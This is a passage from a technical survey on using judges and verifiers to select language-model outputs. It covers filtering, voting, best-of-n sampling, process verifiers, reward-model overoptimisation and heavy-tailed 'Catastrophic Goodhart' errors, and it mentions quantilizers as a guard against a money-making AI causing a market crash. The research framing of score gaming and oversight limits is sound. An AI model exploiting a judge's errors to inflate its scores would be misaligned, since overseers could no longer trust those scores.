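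A judge's performance with a small sampling budget is a poor guide to its performance with a large one. Suppose two judges filter a generator with $p = 0.1$. At a loose threshold, both accept every good output and half the bad ones, so both have a precision of 18% and need about two draws per accepted output. When each threshold is tightened until only 1% of bad outputs pass, the first judge still accepts 50% of good outputs, which gives a precision of 85%, while the second accepts 10%, which gives 53%. If both ROC curves run straight from there to the origin, tightening the thresholds further leaves precision unchanged and only increases the number of draws needed.

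The early results would not have shown which judge was which. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any accuracies observed up to some budget, some judges that fit all of them end at 0% accuracy and others end at 100%. We can rule out a decline if we know that higher-scoring outputs are always at least as likely to be good as lower-scoring ones, but accuracy could still stay where it is or rise to as much as 100%.

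Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and judges. The judges reasoned about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10, and five such scores were averaged. For a few individual questions, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question, estimated the ROC curves and closely predicted the accuracy of selection. Across the GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge did equally well at small budgets, but their results differed clearly at larger ones.

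### Asking more judges, or asking again

If one judge's precision is too low, requiring approval from several can raise it. When the judges err independently, each approval further multiplies the odds that the output is good. At $p = 0.001$, with judges that accept 95% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones, precision is 4.5% with one judge, 69% with two, and 99% with three.

Judges rarely err independently, though. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each bad output its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check. The chance that a bad output passes $k$ checks is the average of $\alpha^k$ over the generator's bad outputs. Outputs with $\alpha$ near 1 form a blind spot that further checks do not remove. If 1% of bad outputs fool every judge and $p = 0.001$, there are about ten such outputs for each good one, so precision cannot exceed about 9%,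 however many judges have to approve.

The errors of the nine language-model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent votes is $k/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$, which is 2.18 for this panel. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

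*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similarly that the votes of ten judges comparing pairs of answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. The judges still shared some errors when they came from different model families or had different prompt styles or training seeds.

A wide voting margin also gives little protection against accepting incorrect outputs. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of seven judges voted on whether code was correct. The panel accepted 53.6% of incorrect programs when the vote was close and 39.1% when it was not.

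Majority voting can also make things worse. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of good and bad outputs that win a majority of $k$ verdicts, where $k$ is odd. Iyengar proves that $k$ verdicts give a lower precision ceiling on a task than one verdict exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Voting lowers precision if it increases the acceptance of bad outputs by a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones. Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted by any one verdict, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over very many verdicts accepts 60%, because it accepts all of the first group and none of the second. If the judge always accepts the same 90% of correct answers and always rejects the rest, voting doesn't change how many correct answers are accepted. With $p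 = 0.4$, precision then falls from 56% to 50%.

Suppose instead that the judge has a 60% chance of accepting each correct answer in any one verdict. Voting raises the acceptance rate for correct answers from 60% to 100%. The judge also accepts more wrong answers, but precision still rises from 46% to 53%.

Taking a majority of several verdicts can favor either wrong or correct answers. Iyengar took answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, drew each verdict from one of eight language-model judges at random, and compared a single verdict with a majority of nine. On MATH-500, the majority vote multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by 1.026. It lowered the ceiling on 61% of tasks, but the average ceiling hardly changed and selection was no more accurate. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges voted to accept. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level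 science questions, the majority vote multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 0.75 and of correct answers by 1.07. The ceiling rose on 86% of tasks, and with 64 answers to choose from, the system selected a correct one 4.8 percentage points more often.

Even on GPQA, always asking for nine verdicts was a poor use of a fixed budget. If each verdict used as much of the budget as a new answer, always asking for nine scored 3.8 points below the best mix of answers and verdicts, while always asking for one scored 2.6 points below it.

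*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* reports more hopeful results. Simply drawing more answers and having the model check its own work gave sustained gains, which took Gemini 1.5 Pro past OpenAI's o1-Preview on popular reasoning benchmarks. These gains are compatible with a ceiling, because a system that starts far below its ceiling can keep improving for a long time, and more careful checking can also raise the ceiling.

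Improving the generator also raises precision, since precision rises with $p$. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on practice problems that the model invents around one hard programming task. The share of correct submissions rose by 35 percentage points without a working judge for the task itself. The method failed when the model initially had almost no chance of solving the task.

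### Better generators, harder mistakes

A better generator can also change $f$. Iyengar analyzed the HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues collected and found that the basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate correlated almost perfectly with ability.

This result and the finding that weak models have more accepted errors can both hold. Iyengar describes the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose a weak model succeeds 10% of the time with $f = 0.015$, a strong one succeeds 90% of the time with $f = 0.31$, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs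 are wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's high $f$ becomes a problem on harder tasks. If its success rate drops to 10% and $f$ stays the same, 74% of its accepted programs are wrong.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) finds the same rise in $f$ for language-model judges in three domains. The paper's explanation is that weak generators make surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, which judges notice easily. Strong generators more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, which produces a well-structured solution with a wrong answer.

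When a judge gives scores, resetting its threshold for each generator may fix part of the problem. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, each with a fixed threshold. The stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of them. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving all the stronger generator's answers higher scores, right or wrong. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to reset, so developers would have to add tests that catch the new mistakes.

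## Keeping the highest-scoring of many outputs

A judge that gives scores can also select without a threshold. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the generator writes $n$ outputs, the judge scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The user always gets an answer, and nobody has to decide how strict the judge should be.

A filter returns a random accepted output, so its precision is an average over all outputs that score above the threshold. Best-of-$n$ returns the highest-scoring output, so its precision depends on how accurate the judge is near the top of the score range. As $n$ grows, the winner comes from a narrower range of top scores.

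Suppose a judge gives scores of 1, 2 or 3, and 1,000 typical outputs divide up like this:

| Score | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 650 | 7% |
| 2 | 249 | 47 | 84% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

A filter that accepts scores of 2 and 3 lets through 250 good outputs and 50 bad ones, so its precision is 83% for any number of draws. If we use best-of-n and break ties at random, the chance of getting a good output depends on $n$:

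| Draws | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good output | 30% | 65% | 80% | 65% | 26% |

The first few extra draws help because they make the batch more likely to contain an output that scores 2. At $n = 1{,}000$, 98% of batches contain at least one output that scores 3, and most outputs that score 3 are bad.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for scores without ties. If $p$ is the generator's success rate, the chance of a good output is

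$$P_n = n\,p\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[H(Y)^{n-1}\right],$$

where $Y$ is the score of a random good output and $H(Y)$ is the share of all outputs that score lower. Any of the $n$ draws can win, the winner has to be good, and the other $n-1$ draws all have to score below it. For large $n$, $H(Y)^{n-1}$ is close to zero unless $Y$ is near the maximum. The accuracy therefore approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, which is also the limit for a filter whose threshold keeps tightening. In the example it is 25%.

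Selecting the highest-scoring output is sometimes more accurate than selecting by accept-or-reject verdicts, and sometimes less. Iyengar tested top-score selection with Weaver, a score that combines several weaker judges. On MATH-500, this method selected a correct answer for 86–93% of problems, compared with about 81% for selection by verdicts. On GPQA, its accuracy was only about 43%, compared with 46–49% when using a single verdict per answer.

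### Why accuracy rises, stalls or falls

Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring good output in the batch beats the highest-scoring bad one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out how this depends on $n$. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ scores from that group is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Only the second term grows with $n$, so the top score comes from the group with the higher mean when $n$ is small and from the group with the wider spread when $n$ is large.

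Suppose good outputs have the higher mean and bad outputs the wider spread. Setting the two maxima equal gives a rough turning point,

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{bad}} - \sigma_{\text{good}})^2}\right).$$

If good outputs score one point higher on average than bad ones, the turning point is about 7 draws when the standard deviation of bad outputs is 0.5 larger than that of good outputs, and about 3,000 draws when it is 0.25 larger.

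Going from one draw to two raises accuracy exactly when a random good output outscores a random bad one more than half the time, because the judge's choice only matters when one output is good and the other is bad. Accuracy in the long run depends on a different condition, so there are four possible patterns, depending on whether accuracy rises or falls at the first step and in the long run.

| | Good outputs dominate the top scores | Bad outputs dominate the top scores |
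|---|---|---|
| Good outputs win most pairs | accuracy keeps rising | accuracy rises, then falls |
| Bad outputs win most pairs | accuracy falls, then rises | accuracy keeps falling |

Accuracy on pairs of answers is a natural test for a reward model trained on pairs, but it therefore predicts only the gain from keeping the better of two outputs instead of generating one. As the number of outputs grows, the chance that the highest-scoring one is good levels off at an intermediate value if the ratio of good to bad outputs approaches a constant at the highest scores. If the scores of good and bad outputs each follow a bell curve, this requires the two curves to have the same mean and spread, but it happens easily with a coarse scale on which many outputs share the maximum score.

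Even when accuracy keeps rising with more draws, it rises more slowly if the judge is imperfect. With a perfect judge, the chance of failure after $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance that a single draw is correct, so doubling $n$ squares the chance of failure. Yano and colleagues find that with an imperfect judge and bell-curve scores, the chance of failure falls only as a power of $n$, so doubling $n$ divides it by a roughly constant factor.

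They also used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance, and together these make accuracy rise and then fall as more answers are drawn. To stop before the fall, a program waits for at least 32 draws, fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and estimates $n^\star$. It stops sampling if the other curve is wider and the batch has already reached $n^\star$. This method needs no correctness labels. With the reward model most prone to the problem, it saved computation and raised accuracy in the cases where more draws did harm. It gave no gain where accuracy was still rising, and it relies on the curve with the higher mean representing the correct answers.

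### How much selection can magnify a mistake

Best-of-n makes any output at most $n$ times as likely as in a single draw, however the scores are distributed. The user can receive an output only if it is among the $n$ draws, and an output $y$ that the generator writes with probability $\pi(y)$ appears among them with probability at most $n\pi(y)$. The same bound holds for any set of outputs, so if the generator produces badly misjudged outputs with probability $\varepsilon$, the user receives one with probability at most $n\varepsilon$.

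If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 1.6% with 16 draws and 100% with 1,000, which guarantees nothing. In the actual worst case, every badly misjudged output gets a top score, so the user receives one whenever the batch contains one. With the same judge, that happens 1.6% of the time for 16 draws and 63% of the time for 1,000.

An output is badly misjudged if its score differs from its true quality by more than $\delta$. With probability at least $1 - n\varepsilon$, the batch contains no such output. In that case, the winner's true quality is within $2\delta$ of the best in the batch, because the winner scored at least as high as the truly best output and each of these two scores is off by at most $\delta$.

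If a selection method makes no output more than $C$ times as likely as under the original generator, the bound holds with $C\varepsilon$ in place of $n\varepsilon$. For a filter that accepts a share $s$ of outputs, $C$ is $1/s$, however many draws it takes to get an acceptance. The filter in the three-score example accepts 30% of outputs, so $C$ is about 3.3. Bad outputs with a score of 3 make up 1% of what it returns, compared with 74% for best-of-1,000.

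Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) applies the same limit to an AI agent's choice of actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If the system simply maximises its winnings, nothing in its objective discourages it from causing a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of a trusted base distribution of actions, such as those a human would take. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times as large. If one in 1,000 actions from the base distribution is disastrous, this bound gives no protection at $q = 1/1{,}000$.

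For a language model, a quantilizer amounts to a filter whose threshold accepts a fraction $q$ of outputs. At the same maximum density ratio, its outputs rank higher on average than those of best-of-n. At $q = 1\%$, the returned output ranks above 99.5% of the generator's outputs on average. Best-of-100 has the same maximum ratio of 100, but its output ranks above only 99.0% on average because it sometimes falls outside the top 1%. Once the threshold is known, both methods need about 100 draws.

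### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers more often measure selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the selected outputs. For best-of-n with no ties, let $u$ be the share of the generator's outputs that the winner outranks. The density ratio at that rank is $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is therefore

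$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms, this is 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 nats for 1,000. The formula overstates the divergence for a generator that often repeats itself. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* derives a tighter bound from the fact that an output with probability $\pi(y)$ can become at most $(1-(1-\pi(y))^n)/\pi(y)$ times as likely. For example, an output that the generator writes half the time can become at most twice as likely.

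Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used KL divergence to chart how true quality changes under selection. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true standard. Its preferences between pairs of answers supplied the training data for smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, which then acted as judges. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score followed

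$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the second curve is for reinforcement learning, which trains the generator on the judge's scores. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

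Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. A curve that peaks at 19 draws would lose its entire gain by about 8,100 draws. Larger judges did better, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the judge's size. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

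*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a generator on preferences without a separate reward model. Yano and colleagues show that accuracy can keep rising instead of falling if good outputs dominate the top scores.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true quality of outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $L$ be the expected number of outputs in the preference data that are relevant to the user's request. With a KL limit of $K$, the average gain in true quality is at most

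$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+L)\}}.$$

The first term limits how far selection can move from the generator, and the second limits how much can be learned from the data about which outputs are good. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log L$, more selection does not raise the bound. More data helps very slowly, since doubling the second term requires raising $L$ to about its fourth power. The model assumes that the quality of one output gives no information about any other, whereas a real reward model can generalise from the answers in its training data.

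The experiments still fit the predicted shape. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each judge, they recorded the best result for any $n$ up to 8,192. With the smallest judges, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in the best result, while the number of comparisons itself explained 57%. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so these results rule out fast growth but barely distinguish between the two slow curves.

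### When errors have heavy tails

A density ratio can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a system behaves like the original generator 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time gives one particular output that the generator would write once in a million draws. That output is now about 10,000 times more likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, which is less than that of best-of-2.

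*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of true quality and an error. It shows that optimizing the score can fail badly when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A system that gives such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from its original distribution. If it uses errors above a million instead, it needs them only once in 100,000 outputs for the same gain, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.00015 nats.

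When errors are heavy-tailed, the system can push its average score as high as it likes while the KL divergence approaches zero, by going further out in the tail. But if true quality has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly, so the outputs are essentially no better than the original generator's. This method of raising the score doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, gaining 10 points this way requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, no matter how far out the system goes.

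The proof shows that such systems exist, but a training method may not find them. Kwa and colleagues prove a more direct result for selection by threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary output with a very large error. If errors are independent and their tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit.

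Gao and colleagues calculate that if errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality, a fixed share of any increase in score reflects a real increase in quality. That share is half when quality and error have equal variance. Under these assumptions, true quality would never fall as the score rises, so the declines they measured must have come from another kind of error.

Heavy tails may not be the explanation. Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score random text and answers from a Llama model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. These tests give little evidence about whether errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues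 think they are not. Capping the score rules out unlimited errors, but bad outputs can still get the top score.

### How accurate the judge has to be

The bound $n\varepsilon$ depends on how often the judge is badly wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of the errors instead. From here on, $\varepsilon^2$ is the judge's mean squared error, measured on the generator's own outputs.

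Selection can magnify this error too. Let $C$ be the average density ratio over the selected outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the judge's average error on those outputs is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For best-of-n, $C$ is at most $n$, so the limit is $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ could be off by up to 0.04 on average for the winners of 16 draws, and by up to 0.32 for the winners of 1,000.

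No method can avoid the problem entirely. Compare any method with an ideal selector that always returns a random good output. If 1% of the generator's outputs are good, the ideal selector makes each of them 100 times likelier, so its $C$ is 100. Now suppose the judge is wrong by 0.1 on every good output and exactly right on all the others. Its mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, is only 0.0001, but its error on the good outputs is $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} = \sqrt{100 \times 0.0001} = 0.1$. Huang and colleagues prove that, when $C$ is at least 16, for any method that works from samples, their probabilities and their scores, there is some task and judge for which the method falls short of the ideal by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, that is 0.025.

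For best-of-n, they bound the shortfall by the sum of two terms. Up to constants and logarithms, these are

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The coverage term $C/n$ falls as $n$ grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output. The error term rises, because a larger batch also contains more of the rare outputs that the judge overrates. The best choice of $n$ leaves a shortfall of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n cannot always reduce the shortfall below about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even when $C$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that is 0.01, or ten times $\varepsilon$.

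Best-of-n does better when the ideal selector's largest density ratio is close to its average density ratio. This is true when outputs are simply right or wrong, because the ideal selector then makes every right output more likely by the same factor. On such tasks, best-of-n comes close to the lower bound if $n$ is well chosen, but choosing $n$ well depends on knowing how accurate the judge is.

### Selecting less greedily

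Huang and colleagues also propose a pessimistic method that separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. A setting $\beta$ controls the strength, and selection works as follows:

1. The generator writes $N$ outputs, and the judge scores them.
2. A program finds the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the weights $\max\{0, (\text{score} - \lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over the batch.
3. The program goes through a batch of outputs, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.
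4. If it accepts none, it returns one more fresh draw.

Suppose five outputs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the maximum possible is 1. With $\beta = 0.12$, the cutoff is 0.5. The program accepts the first output with probability 80%, the second with probability 40%, and the others never. Over many draws like these, two-thirds of the outputs it returns score 0.9 and one-third score 0.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, the cutoff drops to 0, and only 36% of the outputs it returns score 0.9. Best-of-5 would always return the output that scored 0.9.

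When scores run from 0 to 1, no output's probability rises by more than a factor of about $1/\beta$. Extra draws bring the results closer to a fixed distribution rather than further into the tail, so the guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows. With the right $\beta$, the shortfall is about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. This method takes more draws than best-of-n. If $C$ is small and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the theory requires on the order of 1,000 draws rather than 100, but the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is about one-tenth as large. The right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers may not know.

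Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and four reward models as judges. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the generator alone.

| Judge | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

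The pessimistic method prevented a loss of accuracy with the weakest judge and made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison gives it an advantage, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but fixed $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n. In their other GSM8K results with the weakest judge, best-of-n was more accurate than the generator at small $n$, then lost accuracy as $n$ grew.

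Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this method is too conservative because it holds back every departure from the generator's usual outputs, whether or not the judge is likely to be wrong about it. Their alternative, caution, lowers the scores of individual outputs that look unfamiliar. They train a small second network on ordinary answers from the generator to predict the features that the reward model computes in its early layers. This network predicts poorly on answers unlike its training data. Caution subtracts a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from the judge's score and keeps the output with the highest result.

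Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the judge, and trained the second network only on GSM8K problems. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, best $n$ | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Judge's score, $n = 512$ | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty, $n = 512$ | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
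| Penalty alone, $n = 512$ | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Caution recovered the accuracy lost on GSM8K and slightly exceeded the judge's best result. But choosing the most familiar-looking answer and ignoring the judge's score did almost as well as caution on GSM8K, and better on the two harder benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, using the judge's score at $n = 512$ was worse than not using it.

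Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the judge's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was wrong and ignored the required format for the final number. Caution moved it down to 996th. In another example, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

Scoring an answer adds only two network passes, which take about as much compute as running the reward model. Training the second network requires example questions but no correctness labels. Larger versions of that network predicted the features more closely but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted well on unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues' proof that caution beats best-of-n covers only a simplified setting, where the judge's errors are confined to unfamiliar directions in the feature space. Caution barely penalizes a bad answer that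 looks like the generator's usual work, so the judge can still overrate it.

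## Guiding generation step by step with a judge of partial outputs

Filtering and best-of-n both evaluate only finished outputs. For a language model, the closest counterpart to the SAT oracle is a process verifier, a judge that estimates whether an unfinished output can still be completed successfully.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, define an ideal verifier that accepts the beginning of an output exactly when some continuation would make the whole output acceptable. The generator writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and if the verifier rejects a token, the generator draws another. An accepted beginning always has at least one acceptable next token, so with the ideal verifier the generator never reaches a dead end.

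### What a process verifier saves

Suppose a generator writes $D$ random bits and the only acceptable output is all zeros. Filtering takes $2^D$ attempts on average, each $D$ bits long. With a perfect process verifier, each position takes two bit draws on average, or $2D$ in total. For 100 bits, the verifier reduces the average from about $10^{32}$ bit draws to 200.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, explain the gap with density ratios, which measure how much more likely selection makes an output. Selection makes the whole string $2^{100}$ times as likely, so a filter needs about that many attempts. But it makes each bit only twice as likely, given the bits before it. Working bit by bit therefore takes about two attempts per bit, or about 200 in total.

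Botta and colleagues also prove that some tasks are intractable without a process verifier, even when finished outputs are easy to check. In one such task, the generator contains a secret string of $D-1$ bits. It outputs $D-1$ random bits and then adds a last bit that makes the number of ones odd, unless the earlier bits match the secret, in which case it makes the number even. The task is to produce a string with an even number of ones that this generator could have output. Any method has to find the secret by guessing, which takes on the order of $2^{D-1}$ calls to the generator.

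Another task uses a generator with no secrets. It writes random bits, each of which determines whether to include a weight, and the included weights must add up to an exact total. Checking an answer takes only addition, but finding one is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

A perfect process verifier would make the knapsack task easy, but it would have to determine whether the remaining weights can still make up the missing amount, which is the same NP-hard problem. The verifier therefore helps only if there is an efficient way to judge partial outputs. For small routing and scheduling puzzles, a conventional solver can judge them. *Step-by-Step Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) uses one to score each step by the best complete solution still reachable. For most tasks, developers have to train a model to estimate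 whether a partial output can still lead to a good result.

### From yes or no to a probability

A yes-or-no process verifier leads to an acceptable output, but it can distort how often the generator produces each one. For example, if a generator produces three random bits and at least one must be 0, seven of the eight strings are acceptable, and a filter returns each of them equally often. The step-by-step method allows any first two bits and intervenes only after 11, where it forces a 0, so it returns 110 a quarter of the time and each of the other six strings an eighth of the time.

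The distortion can be much worse in ordinary text. Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small language model for a sentence without the letter "e", using a judge that only checked whether the letter had appeared yet. One result included the word "hamburgars". The judge had accepted the start of the word, although the only normal way to finish it needs an "e".

To avoid this, the judge needs to estimate how likely a good ending is. The value function $V^*$ gives the probability that an output will be good if the generator finishes it from its current state. For an empty output, this is the generator's success rate $p$. For a finished output, it is 1 or 0. Writing $\pi$ for the generator's probabilities and $y_{1:h}$ for the first $h$ tokens, we choose each token with a probability proportional to

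$$\pi(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\;V^*(y_{1:h}).$$

In the three-bit example, an output that starts with 0 is always acceptable, and one that starts with 1 has a 3/4 chance of being acceptable. The rule therefore picks 0 as the first bit with probability 4/7, which matches the share of acceptable strings that start with 0 (four of seven).

This works in general because the weights at each step add up to $V^*(y_{1:h-1})$. The probability of a whole output of length $H$ is then

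$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V^*(y_{1:h})}{V^*(y_{1:h-1})} = \pi(y)\,\frac{V^*(y)}{p}.$$

The intermediate values cancel, so bad outputs have probability zero and good ones keep their relative frequencies under the generator, exactly as with a perfect filter. If no token becomes more than $c$ times as likely as it was under the generator, this method takes on the order of $cH$ draws, while a filter may need $2^H$ attempts even when $c = 2$.

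### How small errors grow with length

Developers typically train an approximate value function by having the generator complete many outputs, labeling each partial output with how the completed one turned out, and fitting a model to the labels. The fitted values are never exact, and Rohatgi and colleagues use two small examples to show the effects these errors can have.

In the first example, the generator writes the letters a, b and c at random, and an output is good if it contains no c. The judge is exactly right, except that it scores a partial output too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is an a. The sampler then picks an a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of one half. Over $H$ letters, the expected number of a's exceeds $H/2$ by about $\varepsilon H/4$, while the standard deviation of the count is about $\sqrt{H}/2$. The ratio of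 this excess to the standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 letters, the average output has 52 a's instead of 50, which is hard to notice when the standard deviation is 5. With 10,000 letters, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000 and the standard deviation is only 50, so almost no output looks like a typical output from the correct distribution. Every output is still good, meaning it has no c, so the error changes only how often each good output appears.

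In the other example, quality does suffer. Outputs are strings of bits, and more 1s are better. The target distribution multiplies an output's probability by $e$ (about 2.7) for each 1 it contains, so about 73% of its bits are 1s. The judge gives each partial output the exact value it had before its newest bit was added, which is always within a factor of two of the correct value. But both candidate bits get the same score at every step, so the guidance has no effect. The sampler chooses between the two bits at random, and only half the bits in its outputs are 1s.

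These failures cannot happen if the scores are consistent, meaning that each partial output's score equals the average score of its one-token continuations. Consistent scores are the exact value function for some slightly different standard, so the cancellation above still works and errors do not build up with length. Fitting a model separately to each partial output does not ensure consistency.

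### Letting the generator step back

The lagging judge reveals whether a bit was a good choice, but only after the sampler has gone on to later bits. A sampler that can erase its recent bits could use this information.

Botta and colleagues tried a simple form of backtracking. When a trained verifier rejects the text so far, their program erases the last few tokens, rewrites them with the model's most likely choices, and continues. In their code experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama wrote tests for a function that appends an item to a list. The program could backtrack up to four times per response, erasing four tokens each time. The table gives the number of distinct correct tests as a share of the 800 requested.

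| Method | Distinct correct tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% |
| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% |
| Backtracking at random | 66.3% |
| Backtracking with the trained verifier | 71.4% |
| Backtracking with an exact, rule-based verifier | 71.9% |

The gain over ordinary sampling is about five points, but its size is uncertain because the baseline has a standard error of four points over only five runs. The last two rows suggest that a better verifier would add little here. Allowing ten backtracks instead of four, or erasing ten tokens at a time, did not help. Botta and colleagues suspect that the generator had become the bottleneck, since every forced rewrite gives it another chance to make a mistake.

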